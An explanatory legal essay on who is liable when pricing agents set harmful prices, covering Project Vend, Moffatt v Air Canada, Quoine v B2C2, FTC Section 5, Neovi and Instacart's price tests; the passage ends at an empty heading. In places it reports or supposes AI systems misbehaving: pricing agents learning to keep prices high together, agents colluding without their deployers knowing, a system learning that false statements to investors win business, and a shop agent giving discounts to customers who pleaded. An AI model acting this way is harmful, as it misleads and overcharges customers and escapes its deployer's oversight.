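# Who is liable when pricing agents produce outcomes no one chose

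## Pricing agents and the defence that no one decided

A pricing agent is software that sets or recommends prices and has some freedom in how it reaches the goal its user gives it. Airlines and hotels have automated their prices for decades, and *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox* (Chen, 2026) traces the practice's spread to shops, ticket sellers and restaurants. Much of the software is simple. Chen cites a study of 2018 data from a Dutch online marketplace, which found that over 80 per cent of the products offered by three or more sellers had at least one seller using a basic repricing tool.

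Some of the resulting prices do harm that nobody at the firm chose. For example, a customer pays more than the advertised price, buyers of one race pay more on average than buyers of another, or two rivals' prices rise together and stay up. The firm can respond with the no-one-decided defence, arguing that it is not liable because no person chose the price, intended the pattern, agreed with a rival or could have known. Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the relevant law requires someone to have done or thought, which differs a good deal between contract, consumer protection, discrimination and competition law.

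### How a price comes out of the software

The price that software sets depends on its goal, the data it reads, the rule it follows or learns, and how far a person reviews the result. A very small shop illustrates all four. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, let one of Anthropic's Claude language models run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout.

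Suppose first that the shopkeeper had used a fixed repricing rule that charges five cents less than the corner shop for the same can, but never less than $1.20. If the corner shop charges $2.00, the price is $1.95. If the corner shop drops to $1.10, the price is $1.20. The same input always gives the same output, and an auditor can work out any price from the code, although Chen notes that simple rules become hard to follow once a firm has enough of them. Strictly speaking, this rule is not a pricing agent, because it has no freedom and only does the arithmetic for a price the shopkeeper has in effect chosen.

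A learning algorithm is given a goal and works out its own rule for reaching it. Economists' market simulations mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different prices, records the profit from each and moves towards those that earned more. Say a can costs the shop $1.00. At $2.50 the shop sells 40 cans a week and makes $60; at $3.00 it sells 33 and makes $66; at $3.50 it sells 22 and makes $55. The program settles on $3.00. The shopkeeper chose the goal, the cost figure and the range of prices to try, but didn't enter the final price and may not learn of it until somebody checks. If the corner shop runs such a program too, each program's profit depends on the other's price, and in some experiments programs have learned to keep both prices high.

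Chen separates three components of a learned model: the learning program, the training data that gives it a general picture of the problem, and the input data that describes the case at hand. The same program trained on different data produces a different model. The largest models perform billions of mathematical operations between data and output, so even the people who built them find it extremely difficult to trace one price back to one part of the data.

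The agent that actually ran the office shop was a different type, a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce likely language. Nobody had trained it specially to run a shop. According to Anthropic's June 2025 report *Project Vend*, its written instructions were to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It had tools to search the web, keep notes, exchange messages with customers and change the prices at the checkout.

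Its pricing was poor in ways that neither of the simpler systems' would have been. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge beside it had the same drink for free. It gave discount codes to customers who pleaded for them, announced that it would abolish the codes, and was offering them again within days. A customer can therefore change a language-model agent's price with one message.

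Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for its stock, and made it check costs before quoting prices. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic also gave the agent a manager, a second copy of the model in the role of chief executive, which issued the rule "No pricing under 50% margin." If margin means the share of the selling price, an item that cost $10 had to sell for at least $20. Even the pricing policy came from software, since people had chosen only to install a manager and give it a tool for setting targets.

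Human review can be close, nominal or absent. In the second phase, the agent had to check with a person before it bought anything. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, contrasts a doctor who checks every diagnosis a system makes with a customer-service chatbot that runs with almost no supervision. It also warns of automation complacency, in which the person supervising a system begins to assume it is infallible as it improves, and watches it less. A shopkeeper who clicks "accept" on four hundred recommended prices each morning has probably considered very few of them.

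Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique, is an extreme case. An agent called Luna decides what to sell there and how much to charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs describes its shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers". That may well be true of each price, but Andon Labs decided to open the shop and let Luna set the prices.

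### Who might answer for the price

The deployer is the firm that uses a pricing agent to price its own goods or services, and it is the party the customer knows. Often a separate vendor builds or sells the agent, and a model developer trained the general-purpose model inside it. In the office shop, Anthropic and Andon Labs filled all of these roles between them. An ordinary corner shop would rent its software from a vendor that rents a model from another company. The Law Commission also lists those who collect the data, adapt the model to a particular task, test it and monitor it in use.

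The party closest to the customer in this chain tends not to have the most control over the agent. The deployer can switch the agent off but may have had little say in its design, while the model developer shaped how the agent responds to a pleading customer but never sees the price. Courts have dealt with similar supply chains before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case of the snail in the ginger beer, the producer and not the retailer was liable in negligence. The question is less settled for AI, because courts have yet to work out what duty each party owes. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, expects that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the chain.

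A rival firm is liable for the shop's price only if something connects the two businesses, such as an agreement or possibly a shared vendor whose software sets prices for both.

### Four claims in one defence

The no-one-decided defence bundles together four claims, and a firm may be right about one of them and wrong about another.

"No person set this price" is a claim about an act, and it is literally true of the $3.00 can under the learning algorithm and of the tungsten cubes. The claim relies on the separation Chen describes in algorithmic pricing between the business decisions people make and the prices a firm actually charges. A defendant can also frame it as a claim about causation, arguing that the software's unexpected output was an intervening cause that broke the chain between anything the firm did and the harm.

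The defence that "no person intended the pattern" concerns many prices at once. Suppose the learning algorithm could set a separate price for each floor of the office building, and it charged the third floor $3.50 because people there kept buying at that price. Most of them are women, but nobody told the program anyone's sex or wanted women to pay more.

Suppose the corner shop is back in the example, with its own agent. Both shops charge $3.00 for a can that competition would have brought down to $2.00, and the two owners have never spoken. The claim that "no person agreed with a rival" is then true in the ordinary sense of the words. The Law Commission describes a more troubling case, in which two competitors' agents interact and collude on price without the firms that deployed them knowing.

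"No person could have known" is the strongest of the four claims, and firms will be tempted to make it when they mean only that nobody knew. The shopkeeper who never opened the sales report did not know about the third floor, but a careful shopkeeper might have opened it. Once a customer has complained, the firm can no longer truthfully say that nobody knew, at least about the prices it charges from then on.

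### What a law may require someone to have thought

A law's mental element is the state of mind it requires for liability, though some laws require none. The table lists the main possibilities and the claim a firm would naturally raise against each.

| Mental element | What the other side must prove | Claim the firm would raise |
|---|---|---|
| None | The act or the result, and that it was the firm's | No person set this price |
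| Negligence | The firm failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm | No person could have known |
| Knowledge or recklessness | Someone knew, or saw the risk and unreasonably took it | No person knew (a weaker claim than "could have known", and sufficient if true) |
| Intent | Someone aimed at the result | No person intended the pattern |
| Agreement | The firm and a rival reached an understanding | No person agreed with a rival |

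If the law requires no mental element, three of the four claims are irrelevant. The firm can only deny that setting the price was its own act or that the act caused the harm.

Harm can be foreseeable in negligence even if the exact way it came about was not. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that has passed a huge number of safety tests and then injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The injury would be foreseeable if a machine moving about the same rooms as a child might hurt the child somehow, however unlikely that was. The makers could still escape liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution. By analogy, the question in the office shop would be whether a careful shopkeeper would have expected bad quotes from an agent that did not check its costs, even if nobody could have predicted the price of a tungsten cube on a given afternoon.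 The Law Commission also warns that if everyone expects AI to do unexpected things, perhaps every harm it causes is foreseeable, and the test no longer helps to distinguish between cases.

Knowledge and recklessness are harder to prove against a firm that never checks its agent's output. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to persuade someone to enter certain financial agreements. In the Law Commission's example, a company has an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements win more business. No employee reads the messages. The company could hardly be said to have known that any particular statement was false, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. Such a firm is therefore better placed under a law that requires knowledge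 than under one that requires care.

Agreement, the last item in the table, differs in kind from the others because it takes two parties. A shopkeeper may want high prices, know that the corner shop will match them, and still have agreed to nothing. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, requires a "contract, combination or conspiracy", so courts have long treated tacit collusion as lawful, Chen explains. According to Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's overview, European law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, while American courts have traditionally demanded more explicit evidence of coordination. Software does not remove an agreement that people have already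 made, so if the two shopkeepers settle on $3.00 and then program it in, they still have an ordinary cartel.

### Attribution: when the act is the firm's

A firm can act only through people and machines, so the law needs rules of attribution, which treat what they did as the act of the firm. The best-known rule concerns employees. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, an employer is liable for the torts (civil wrongs) that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It does not cover an employee's independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all, traditionally called a "frolic".

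Despite its name, a pricing agent does not fit this scheme. Desai (2026) notes that in computer science an agent is software that perceives, reasons and acts to carry out a user's instructions, while in law an agent is a person who consents to act for another person and under that person's control. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person and can neither hold rights nor owe duties. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way that neither designer nor user expected, the user is in the same position as with any other broken instrument and cannot plead that the program was on a frolic.

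DeMott wrote around 2006 about programs that kept within fixed constraints. An agent that announces a new discount policy and then drops it is not much like a fax machine. But DeMott's argument depends on legal personality, not on how simple the program is, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same view of AI in 2026. Chen reports that some scholars would instead ascribe criminal intent to the most advanced systems. The Law Commission raises legal personality for AI as a "potentially radical" reform, but doubts that current systems are advanced enough to justify it.

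Treating software as a tool can disadvantage the customer. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Taskforce's final statement, explains that a firm can be vicariously liable only for a person who is liable, so it cannot be vicariously liable for the tool itself. If a shop assistant carelessly gives a customer false information, in circumstances that amount to a tort, the employer is liable however well it chose and trained the assistant. If a pricing agent gives the same information, there is no employee's wrong for which the firm can be vicariously liable. The customer has to show that some person was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the software, or that the firm owed a duty it cannot delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.

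Consumer regulators start from a business's own duties to its customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells British businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even when another company designed or supplied it.

To convict a company of most offences that require knowledge or intent, a prosecutor in England has to find a human being whose state of mind the law will treat as the company's. A pricing agent has no state of mind that the law recognises, so if no human being had the required knowledge or intent, there may be nothing to attribute to the company. The Law Commission calls the possible result a "liability gap", but adds that a gap is not automatically a fault in the law, since plenty of harm that people cause leads to no liability either.

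Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's *Civil Code* has barred part of the defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The wording is broad enough to cover model developers, vendors and deployers. They may all still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' share of the blame.

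## Who is bound by a price a machine offers

Air Canada tried a version of the argument that California has since barred. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares, which are cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already flown could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a web page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the lower fare within a week. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle and the dispute went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

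### A careless statement about a price

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would also cover a human ticket clerk, for whose statements an employer is ordinarily liable. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, read this as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

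Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that the duty arose from the relationship between a business and its customer. Relying on the chatbot was reasonable because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at the full fare.

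The reasoning on negligence in *Moffatt* is brief. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that produced test results and error logs would have had more evidence to support its case. A firm can therefore still argue, at least in theory, that no person could have known the answer would be wrong, but showing that no person wrote the answer does not help it.

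An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about 380 Canadian dollars each way, and the airline offered no other figure. The tribunal added taxes and charges to that fare, compared the result with what Moffatt had paid, and awarded the difference, $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal's own component figures give a difference of $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt $20. Although the award was compensation for a tort, it had much the same effect as holding the airline to the price its chatbot had described.

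The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Sookman (2024), a lawyer, describes it in the commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the standard terms of its tickets, but did not produce a copy, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted term would have protected the airline.

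### Contracts that no person reviewed

A customer who accepts a price offered by a machine can rely on contract law and does not have to prove carelessness. Courts settled the basic point with ticket machines. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a judgment about two trading programs, recalls Lord Denning's 1971 explanation that the owner of a machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in. In 2007 an English court applied the same reasoning to software that quoted for insurance and issued the policies. The insurers had to honour each policy even while they did not know it existed.

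American states have put the rule into legislation. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute, as has the District of Columbia, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an overview by the law firm Proskauer. Section 14 of the act, as enacted in Minnesota (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Minnesota Statutes 325L.14*, 2025), allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for example when the person does something they have reason to know will complete the purchase. A customer who persuades the office shop's agent to sell a tungsten cube below cost, and pays, therefore probably has a binding contract.

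Section 14 removes the objection that no person reviewed the transaction, but it leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law and does not guarantee that every price will stand. Another section of the act lets an individual cancel an order placed by mistake if the seller's software gave no chance to correct it, provided that the individual reports the mistake promptly, returns the goods and has not benefited from them. Sellers have no matching right when their own software goes wrong and must rely on the general law of mistake.

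In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted a *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. It has no force in a state until that state enacts it. Article 5 resembles the American rule. Under Article 7, what an automated system does counts as the act of whoever uses it for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to decide otherwise. Under Article 10, using an automated system does not in itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate model law meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the UNCITRAL law and other recent UNCITRAL texts.

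UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists factors that may help to identify the user, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. These factors will usually point to the deployer, such as a shop, even if it rents its pricing agent from a vendor. The customer can then hold the shop to the price. The model law leaves intact any claim the shop may have against the vendor, so the shop can try to recover its loss.

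### The trades in *Quoine*

A seller may still argue that the price was a mistake. Contract law generally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, with a narrow exception for unilateral mistake, where one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide how to apply that exception to a contract that two programs had made without either side knowing at the time.

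Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and did about 98 per cent of the market-making on it, continuously placing buy and sell orders so that other people could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its trading program. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders to trade ether, a cryptocurrency, against bitcoin. The remaining orders dwindled over six days.

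Two customers, the firm Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. For times when there were too few, one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04.

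B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the going rate. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in the exchange's conditions that made filled orders irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price.

### The programmer's state of mind

The four judges in the majority started from the fact that each contract was formed when one program accepted the other's offer, without any person knowing. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before each deal and to consider whether they would have agreed to it. The majority called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not agreed that they could check the terms before each deal.

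The judges then decided that the knowledge that mattered was Boonen's, because he had programmed B2C2's software. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had told it to do, and the court could trace the price back to him.

The majority considered what was known from the writing of the program until the contract was made. Commentators had objected that a programmer can hardly know of a mistake that somebody else will make months later, and that users of trading software might therefore escape the law of mistake altogether. The majority answered that the programmer need only have had that type of mistake in mind. It also took into account anything the programmer or the person running the program learned later, so a trader who discovers that others are buying in error and leaves the software on to profit from their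 mistake cannot plead ignorance.

The court therefore had to decide whether Boonen had programmed the fallback price when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and had done so to take advantage. It found that he had not. He had set the price mainly to keep the software running when orders were scarce, and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened then. He had already lowered it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely and did not know that Quoine's program had failed. To have known of the buyers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events".

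The majority also rejected the defence on a separate ground. In its view, the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, but had not been mistaken about the price, since both programs had worked as intended. Their mistake was therefore about the circumstances of the contract and not about its terms. This distinction goes back to *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a buyer who wrongly thought that the oats he was buying were old. It is harder to apply to software, because almost any absurd price that a program produces could be described as the result of a wrong assumption about how the program, or the market it reads, would behave.

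Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, and the court left the amount of damages for a later stage.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the trades be undone. He agreed that the common law of mistake did not fit, and turned to equity, the more flexible body of rules that Singapore courts can use to set a contract aside. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades, and found the answer in an email Boonen sent Quoine at 6.15 the next morning with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority thought the email showed only what Boonen believed after the trades, and suggested that he had not been planning to exploit a mistake. Mance, who wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", thought it showed that B2C2 was keeping a windfall it had recognised as an error as soon as a human being looked.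 No third party had come to depend on the trades, and nobody suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 except by taking away its gain.

### When the programmer cannot predict the price

The majority's test fits *Quoine* almost perfectly because Boonen had typed the disputed price into the program himself. In that respect, B2C2's software was closer to the fixed repricing rule in the corner-shop example than to a pricing agent. The majority stated its rule only for deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

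A learning algorithm may contain no such number, but a court could still ask, as the majority did, what type of outcome its programmer had in mind. Suppose a firm trains a buying agent to find goods as cheaply as possible, and in testing the agent learns to search for other sellers' pricing errors. The programmer then knows enough for this test, even without knowing which seller will make an error or when. If the agent learns to do this only after its release, the programmer knows nothing about it, and the case depends on whether anyone running the agent noticed.

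With a language model, it is unclear whether the programmer is the model developer, the vendor or the deployer's employee who wrote its instructions. It may be that none of them thought about the price of a particular item. The majority's reference to the person running the program helps by bringing in the deployer's staff, but it also favours a firm whose staff are inattentive. The firm loses that advantage if its staff are wilfully blind, because Singapore courts treat wilful blindness as actual knowledge.

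UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when an automated system acts. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL ultimately left the matter to judges.

Mance's test works better for unpredictable agents, because it does not depend on finding a programmer. It is also easy to apply when the price is 250 times the market rate. The result would be much less certain for a price 40 per cent below the usual one, which might be an error, a clearance sale or an agent's experiment. Businesses would have to wait for a court to tell them which of their contracts were safe.

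### Escaping an obvious mistake

Suppose a shop's pricing agent lists a $1,000 coffee machine at $4, the same ratio as in *Quoine*. A customer who tells friends about the glitch and orders twenty machines is unlikely to keep them. At common law, a buyer who actually knows that the price is a mistake cannot enforce the contract, and courts infer knowledge from the circumstances. In *Digilandmall*, an earlier Singapore case about a mistaken price for goods ordered online, the Court of Appeal held that a judge may find actual knowledge if the buyer was probably aware of the error. Courts consider the buyer's own experience and what a reasonable person would have realised. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the court found from the earlier negotiations and trade custom that the buyer could not reasonably have believed the sellers meant the price they had written.

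A customer who honestly believes the $4 price is correct is in a stronger position. Singapore law allows a court to set the contract aside if a reasonable person would have known of the mistake, but only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably. As the Singapore court read them, the English cases seem on balance not to let a court set the contract aside even then. If the buyer is another firm's automated purchasing agent, the majority's test in *Quoine* applies, and the seller will probably lose unless someone at the other firm had planned for such errors or noticed this one.

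The shop also has to show that it made a mistake. A clerk who means to type $1,000 but types $4 has made one. If a learning algorithm sets the price at $4, nobody intended a different price, and the customer can cite the majority in *Quoine* to argue that the software worked as designed and the shop was wrong only about what it would do. A shop would have better evidence of what it meant to charge if it had set a minimum price that the agent ignored. It can hardly plead mistake over orders it accepts after discovering the error.

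Article 8 of the UNCITRAL model law, which is optional for states that adopt the law, deals with this problem. The other party may not rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The rule applies even when the system works as designed, so the shop would not have to find a fault in the software. It would probably protect the shop against the customer with twenty coffee machines.

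It would do less for the office shop. An agent that has given discounts to anyone who pleaded for them will do so again, and a seller that knows this could reasonably have expected the next one. The Law Commission's concern about foreseeability applies here too, because as an agent's unreliability becomes better known, its user will find it harder to call a bad price unexpected.

Sellers can also protect themselves through contract terms. Quoine tried to do so with a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the statement had never become part of the contract because Quoine had not given its users sufficient notice of it. Trading firms can negotiate such terms with each other. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard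 terms for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of May 2026. A shop that sells to the public has less freedom, because consumer law may restrict its terms and a regulator may treat a price that the shop regularly refuses to honour as misleading.

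## The FTC and personalised prices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency for consumer protection and competition, is the US regulator most likely to act against a misleading price. It relies mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". (Section 5 separately prohibits unfair methods of competition.) The FTC can bring a case even if the customer had no binding contract, and it does not have to prove that anyone at the firm meant to do harm.

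### Deception and unfairness

Both tests appear in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), a draft about firms that set a price for one customer from data about that customer. A practice is deceptive if:

- the firm says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead a consumer
- a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand it in that misleading way
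- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

The test for unfairness also has three parts:

- consumers suffer a substantial injury because of the practice, or probably will
- they cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Suppose the office shop's agent lists a can at $3.00 and the checkout charges $3.50. The listed price is a statement that a reasonable customer would believe, and it probably affected the decision to buy. That is enough for deception, and the FTC would not have to find out who or what added the 50 cents. A retailer can also deceive by leaving something out. The FTC argues that shoppers reasonably expect the price on a shelf or product page to be the same for everyone who looks at it at that moment, so a retailer that personalises the price without saying so may mislead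 them.

The FTC can prove unfairness without a false or missing statement, but it must show that the firm's practice caused the injury or was likely to. A firm could reply that no person set the price. A federal appeals court considered a similar argument in a 2010 case about cheques.

### The cheques that nobody created

From 2000 to 2006, the company Neovi ran Qchex, a website that turned bank details into cheques. A user registered with a name and an email address, entered an account number, and chose a payee and an amount. The software produced a cheque that needed no signature, and Qchex sent it by email or post. Fraudsters typed in other people's account numbers. Neovi froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, which had produced nearly 155,000 cheques totalling over $402 million.

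Qchex argued that it had not created any of these cheques, because nothing could happen on the site "without user input". In *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.* (2010), Judge McKeown replied that the users could not have created a cheque without the software either. She called the company's logic absurd, because it implied that cheques existed but "no one is doing the creating or the delivering". By the same logic, a publisher could deny that it creates books because authors supply the words. More than one party can be responsible for a single breach of the act, and Qchex was liable for its own part, creating and delivering cheques without verifying them.

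McKeown also held that the FTC did not need to prove actual knowledge of the harm. A firm whose practices contribute to other people's fraud can be liable if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of those practices. Qchex had received hundreds of letters and thousands of calls about unauthorised cheques, and its president testified that the company had expected fraud from the beginning. One safeguard it tried, starting in 2005, was to pay between three and twenty cents into a new user's bank account and ask the user to report the amount. But it did not apply this check to emailed cheques, and a user who passed it for one account could draw on others.

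The court easily found the other elements met. A small harm to many people can be a substantial injury. Some victims probably never noticed the withdrawals, and those who did had to spend time and money getting refunds, so they could not reasonably have avoided the loss. The FTC's expert said large banks offered the same service more cheaply and securely.

A firm that deploys a pricing agent is in a weaker position than Qchex because it deals with customers directly. Its own software quotes the price, and it takes the money. A vendor is more like Qchex because it supplies a system that other businesses use on their customers, and it could argue that a particular harm was not predictable. A deployer might try the same argument, but McKeown was discussing firms that contribute to other people's schemes, and it is not clear that predictability matters when the firm charges the price itself.

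### Refunds and penalties

A firm's knowledge matters more when the FTC asks for money. In *Neovi*, the trial court ordered the defendants to give up $535,358 in revenue, and they objected too late to the court's power to do so. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b), the provision the FTC had relied on in many such cases, does not authorise courts to award money. The FTC now has to use other parts of the act, some of which require proof of the firm's state of mind.

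| What the FTC wants | What it must show about the firm's knowledge |
|---|---|
| An order to stop the practice | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking a specific FTC rule | Nothing |
| Refunds for breaking Section 5 alone | A reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| A civil penalty for breaking a specific FTC rule | The firm knew, or the circumstances imply that it knew, that the act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it |
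| A civil penalty for a practice the FTC has already condemned in a contested case against another firm | The firm actually knew that the practice was unlawful |
| A civil penalty for breaking an order against the firm itself | Nothing |

A firm whose agent misleads customers in an unexpected way may therefore have to stop but be able to keep the money. To get refunds for a breach of Section 5 alone, the FTC must first win an administrative order. It must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent", so the firm's own ignorance does not prevent refunds. That is a strong description of an error nobody caught, but it fits better if the firm kept the agent running after customers complained.

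Customers may also be able to sue under state consumer protection laws. *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, notes that these laws generally allow private suits and that many refer to Section 5 to define what is unfair or deceptive. The FTC's view of a pricing practice can therefore affect cases it does not bring.

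### Instacart's price tests

Instacart is an American company that sells supermarkets' groceries online for delivery or collection. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software shows different shoppers different prices for the same product so that retailers can learn how much a price change affects sales. Instacart told retailers that Eversight could raise their sales by 1 to 3 per cent. Its website said that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and described the price changes as "negligible".

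*Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a study by the American think tank Groundwork Collaborative with Consumer Reports and the non-profit news organisation More Perfect Union, measured the price differences from outside Instacart. The researchers ran five tests in September 2025 at two Target and three Safeway stores. In each test, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, filled a basket with the same 18 to 20 products from the same store, and took screenshots of the prices without buying anything. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent in usable results.

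About 74 per cent of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The price of a whole basket varied by about 7 per cent. In Seattle, the same basket came to $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8 per cent of shoppers saw the lowest total.

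Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7 per cent difference could amount to about $1,200 a year for a household of four. The figure compares a family that always sees the highest total with one that always sees the lowest. If Instacart assigned shoppers to new groups at random for each test, a family would pay more than its neighbours in some weeks and less in others, and much of the difference would cancel out.

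The researchers also compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and found no statistically meaningful connection. The sample was small and did not represent the American population, so they could have missed a weak connection. But the result fits Instacart's account that it assigned customers at random and used no personal or demographic data in the tests. The company added that consumer-goods manufacturers advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

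Instacart also said that only ten retailers ran such tests and that its retail partners "set and control their prices". But Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge for its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Instacart was therefore a vendor to the retailers that used its software and a deployer for the Target products. Under *Neovi*, the retailers' part in the prices would not by itself clear Instacart of liability. People decided to experiment on shoppers without telling them, even if software may have picked the $4.79 price for the eggs, and the FTC could challenge that decision as a practice in its own right.

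It is less certain that the tests broke Section 5. The FTC could argue that Instacart misled shoppers by not telling them that others saw lower prices, since knowing this might have sent them to another shop. Instacart could answer that everyone saw the exact price before paying. If the FTC argued that the tests were unfair, the loss to each shopper was small, but there were many shoppers, and they could hardly avoid a test they did not know about. The FTC would also have to consider the shoppers who saw lower prices and Instacart's argument that the tests helped retailers keep essential items affordable.

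The crossed-out prices are better evidence of deception. In one test, a bottle of ketchup cost every shopper $4.99, but the "original" price beside it was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. At most one of these can have been the usual price for everybody, and courts have long treated a false claim that a product usually costs more as deceptive.

Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it would end the experiments, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025). Four days earlier, the FTC had announced that Instacart would pay $60 million in refunds to settle a lawsuit over other practices, including its advertising of free delivery. The settlement did not resolve whether the price tests were lawful.

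### The FTC's proposed disclosures

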